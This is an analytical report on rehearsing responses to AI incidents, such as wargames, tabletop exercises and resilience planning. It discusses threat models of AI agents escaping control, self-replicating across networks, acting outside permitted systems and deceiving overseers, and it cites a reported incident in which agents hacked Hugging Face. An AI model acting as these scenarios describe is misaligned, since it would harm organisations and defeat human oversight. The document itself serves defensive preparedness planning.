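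Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis in the European exercises. Governments can shorten such delays. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests preparing protocols that international bodies can activate without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. An exercise could give officials one hour to use such a protocol, instead of the week that passes between turns in Robot Insurgency.

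### An opponent nobody can play

People write the AI system's moves in most exercises, so the moves are limited to strategies those people can think of. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes Schelling's point that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. If a future system is more capable than its human stand-ins, defenders who beat the stand-ins have learned little about whether they would beat the system.

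Breaking Defense's *Simulating a Super Brain* (2019) suggests a way for human players to imitate an AI's faster coordination. The AI side's players sit in one room and talk freely, while their opponents sit in separate rooms and send messages through an umpire, who delivers them a turn late. This setup speeds up the AI side's coordination relative to its opponents', but it doesn't give its players better ideas.

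An AI model could also play the opponent. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University tried an off-the-shelf model, with a little extra prompting, against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) says the aim was to see whether the model could credibly act as a state. That is a different question from how a more capable system would behave when acting for itself.

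A model's surprising moves can also mislead. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that human players sometimes "play the game" instead of the problem, for example by gambling everything on the last turn because the game ends there. It warns that AI agents are particularly prone to this if their designers specify the reward carelessly.

An exercise in which people play an advanced AI can reveal gaps in a defense, but it can't show that the defense is adequate. If a stronger opponent does at least as much damage as a weaker one, defenders who lose to a mediocre human team would also lose to a more capable system, while a win tells them nothing about how they would fare against that system. A company that takes 38 minutes to reach its executive has that problem whoever the opponent is. War on the Rocks makes a related point about nuclear games, that they produce data about what human players decide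 and why.

A company that fails to stop a human attacker would not always fail to stop an AI system. If the attacker succeeded by breaking into a building, the company might do better against a system that can't physically enter one.

Designers can also assume that the opponent has succeeded without working out how, much as an assumed-breach test does. Each turn, the control team could take something away from the defenders, starting with company chat, then the monitoring screens, the administrators' logins and the phones. It would record when the response breaks down, because the help a team needs depends on which losses it can cope with.

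The AI opponent's abilities need some limit, because players facing an opponent that can do anything learn only that they lose. Gruetzemacher favours defences based on physical and mathematical constraints that even a superintelligent system could not get around, such as giving power stations a physical shutdown that only people can operate. The control team could rule that the opponent never gets past these defences.

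Varying the opponent's ability at random would also help. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) did something similar with a fictional AI weapon, giving some teams an accurate version and others an inaccurate one. If players respond the same way to a weak agent and a strong one, their plan probably doesn't depend on guessing its ability.

These exercises do not show what a system more capable than humans would try. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted an analysis of the agents' motives and a way to communicate with them, but the control team could only have made up such an analysis. Most exercises also begin with an alarm, which assumes the system has already made a mistake that a sufficiently capable one might avoid.

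### Failures that no list contains

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are. Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's argument to AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. In a complex system, failures interact in ways nobody can foresee. If the system is also tightly coupled, it has little slack, so failures spread before anyone understands them. Companies are now putting fast and unpredictable agents into systems that already have both properties. Jackson concludes that we should expect "normal AI accidents".

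A longer list of failure modes would not solve this, because there would be too many combinations to rehearse. Fifty failure modes can combine into 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. At one exercise a week, a company would need about 24 years to rehearse the pairs and 377 to rehearse the sets of three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise whose scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a loss of control at an AI company, then added foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure. One participant thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered all the possible threats.

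However, responders may not need a complete list. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when. A company can identify the response functions it depends on and rehearse losing them, whatever combination of faults might cause the loss. The eight functions in the earlier matrix make only 28 pairs, so the company could rehearse losing each pair within a few years.

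In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It was the kind of accident Perrow described, because a safety product caused it and the update reached many machines at almost the same time. A hospital that had practised working on paper was better off, even if its planners had never imagined that cause. But staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and a plan that only said "restore" would not have provided enough people to do it.

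General functions can also do damage when responders misunderstand the system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because their instruments suggested there was too much water in the system, when water was actually escaping through a stuck valve. They knew how to perform the step, but it made the accident worse. Exercise players could guard against this by naming, before each major action, the reading that would show it had backfired and the person watching that reading.

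Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable doesn't establish how often they will happen or that they will be catastrophic. Jackson is mainly concerned with incidents that cost millions or billions of dollars, which fall short of a national catastrophe but could still add up. Exercises suit incidents of that size well. Interaction is harder to deal with when the first accident is severe enough to leave no chance to recover and learn from it.

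### When nobody gets a second try

An after-action report is useful only if the organisation survives to act on it. Cyber Storm's players return after two years and banks repair the weaknesses that testers find, but after an irreversible catastrophe there may be nobody able to correct anything.

Suppose each serious AI incident has a probability q of being irreversible, independently of the others. The average number of recoverable incidents before the first irreversible one is (1 − q)/q. If q is 10%, people get nine chances to learn on average, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they get none. If q is 50%, the average is one, and the chance of at least three recoverable incidents is 12.5%. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Since nobody knows q, this warning is more a reason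 to act quickly than a forecast.

This moves the most valuable part of a rehearsal towards the beginning of the incident. Imagine 14 copies of an agent that double in number every six hours, and responders who can clean at most 10,000 computers. The number of copies after t hours is

N(t) = 14 × 2^(t/6),

which passes 10,000 after about 57 hours. Responders with ten times the capacity would have 77 hours, a gain of only 20. Noticing the agent a day earlier gains 24. Real agents would run short of computers or money at some point, so the growth would not stay this regular, but early on a better alarm may be worth more than a much larger response team.

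An exercise on stopping an AI system early would open with signs that could be innocent and end when stopping no longer helps. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests linking tests for dangerous abilities to thresholds and measures planned in advance. A company could rehearse this by telling its executives on a Thursday that a model due for release on Monday has crossed a threshold. In some runs the signs should turn out to be harmless. Otherwise players learn to treat every odd log entry as a sign of disaster, and the organisers never find out how often players would stop a harmless system.

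Gruetzemacher argues that if regaining control is impossible, there is no need for a response plan, only for investment that makes such a situation recoverable. That investment is needed, but responders in the first hours can't know whether control can be regained, so they still need a plan for the period when stopping the AI might work.

### Prevention and response

One could argue from this that rehearsing a response is a poor use of effort. The engineers who would take part in an exercise could often be limiting what an agent can reach instead. Officials who think they can manage a disaster may also accept a greater risk of one. British planners concentrated on coping with influenza and neglected ways to stop its spread. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) recommends preventive controls on where a system is deployed, what it could affect and what it has permission to do.

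People who favour response planning reply that prevention will sometimes fail. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone would not prevent more incidents like the Hugging Face attack as agents become more capable. Gruetzemacher adds that existing work is almost all about alignment and prevention, so the easier improvements left may be in response. He recommends resilience partly because it does not require companies to slow down. That makes it politically easier to adopt, but critics fear that a government could settle for it and avoid harder measures.

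Let p be the chance of a serious failure and c the chance that responders contain it. Then

P(catastrophe) = p × (1 − c).

If an AI failure has a 10% chance of occurring and responders have a 20% chance of containing it, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Halving the chance of failure reduces that to 4%, and so does raising the chance of containment to 60%. Which is better depends on the resources each would take, and nobody has good estimates for either. If responders could never contain the failure, only prevention helps.

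In practice, emergency preparedness and prevention overlap. Players in Robot Insurgency mostly asked for things a country has to build beforehand, such as protected infrastructure. Somani and colleagues, writing about emergency preparedness, also recommend better protection for model weights and stronger safety cultures. A two-hour exercise takes little away from prevention, particularly if its findings go to the people who set the agents' permissions. A permanent programme of large exercises would be harder to defend if the company had still not limited those permissions.

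### Harm from the exercises themselves

An attacker can learn from a published report which defences failed, and the report can also end up in the training data of the systems it describes. Secrecy also causes problems, as British councils discovered after Exercise Cygnus. As a compromise, organisers could publish the general finding, the deadline and the person responsible, and withhold the technical details until somebody has fixed the fault.

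The organisation then has an excuse to hold back whatever embarrasses it. Independent observers can reduce this risk by seeing the full record and saying publicly whether the short version is fair. The Hugging Face investigation is a partial model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood Research, published on the same day. But the outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios. Observers who rely on a company for access may also hesitate to annoy it.

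Exercises might also teach officials to see AI mainly as a contest with China. China is the scripted adversary in RAND's Societal Warfare games and a competitor in Two Moonshots. Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted more aggressive responses, which would require bypassing the government's usual processes. An official who has rehearsed such responses several times may find them easier to carry out.

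There is no good evidence yet that players' attitudes change. Smith and colleagues report that players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China, so the format does not always encourage hostility. RAND could ask players about their trust in China before and after each game, and could write a scenario in which Beijing asks Washington for help.

AI tools create a newer danger because they can remove the label that marks a report as fictional. In an example from Eurasia Review's article on the 1979 false alarm, one assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response. An officer then sees three reports that agree, although all of them come from the same fiction. Organisers can test for this by giving the tools a labelled report and checking whether the label is still there in the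 final output.

Exercises can also give false assurance by turning a plan into a more convincing fantasy document. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. The two percentages measure different things, but they are a reason to distrust self-reported confidence. An observer should therefore report which functions the exercise tested and which it left out, and never certify a company as "prepared".

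### Which failures are worth rehearsing

The ratings below are judgements. An exercise counts as informative if its results would probably carry over to a real incident.

| Failure mode | Value of an exercise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its permitted systems | Informative | Staff can make the real decisions, and a red team can time the real stops |
| A faulty update reaches many users | Informative | Nothing works against the responders, and past outages provide realistic details |
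| Monitoring fails | Informative | The control team can switch off the screens and watch what people do |
| Somebody steals model weights | Partly informative | It tests detection and notification, but no response can recover the copy |
| Criminals misuse a model at scale | Partly informative | It tests how a company closes accounts and warns people, which is no help once anyone can download the model |
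| A virus made with AI escapes | Partly informative | It shows who decides and who warns the public, but only laboratories can test whether they would detect the virus |
| Several systems fail through an unforeseen interaction | Partly informative | People can practise losing response functions, but not recognising an interaction nobody has imagined |
| Hostile agents spread across many networks | Partly informative | It tests early stopping and backup communications, but not the strategy of a more capable opponent |
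| People slowly become unable to manage without AI | Partly informative | A day's work without the system reveals lost skills, while a two-hour discussion has no crisis to respond to |
| A system deceives its overseers in a way nobody has thought of | Uninformative | Designers can plant only the tricks they know, and a successful deception raises no alarm |
| Control is permanently lost | Uninformative after that point | No useful response is left to rehearse, so the exercise has to cover the hours or months before |
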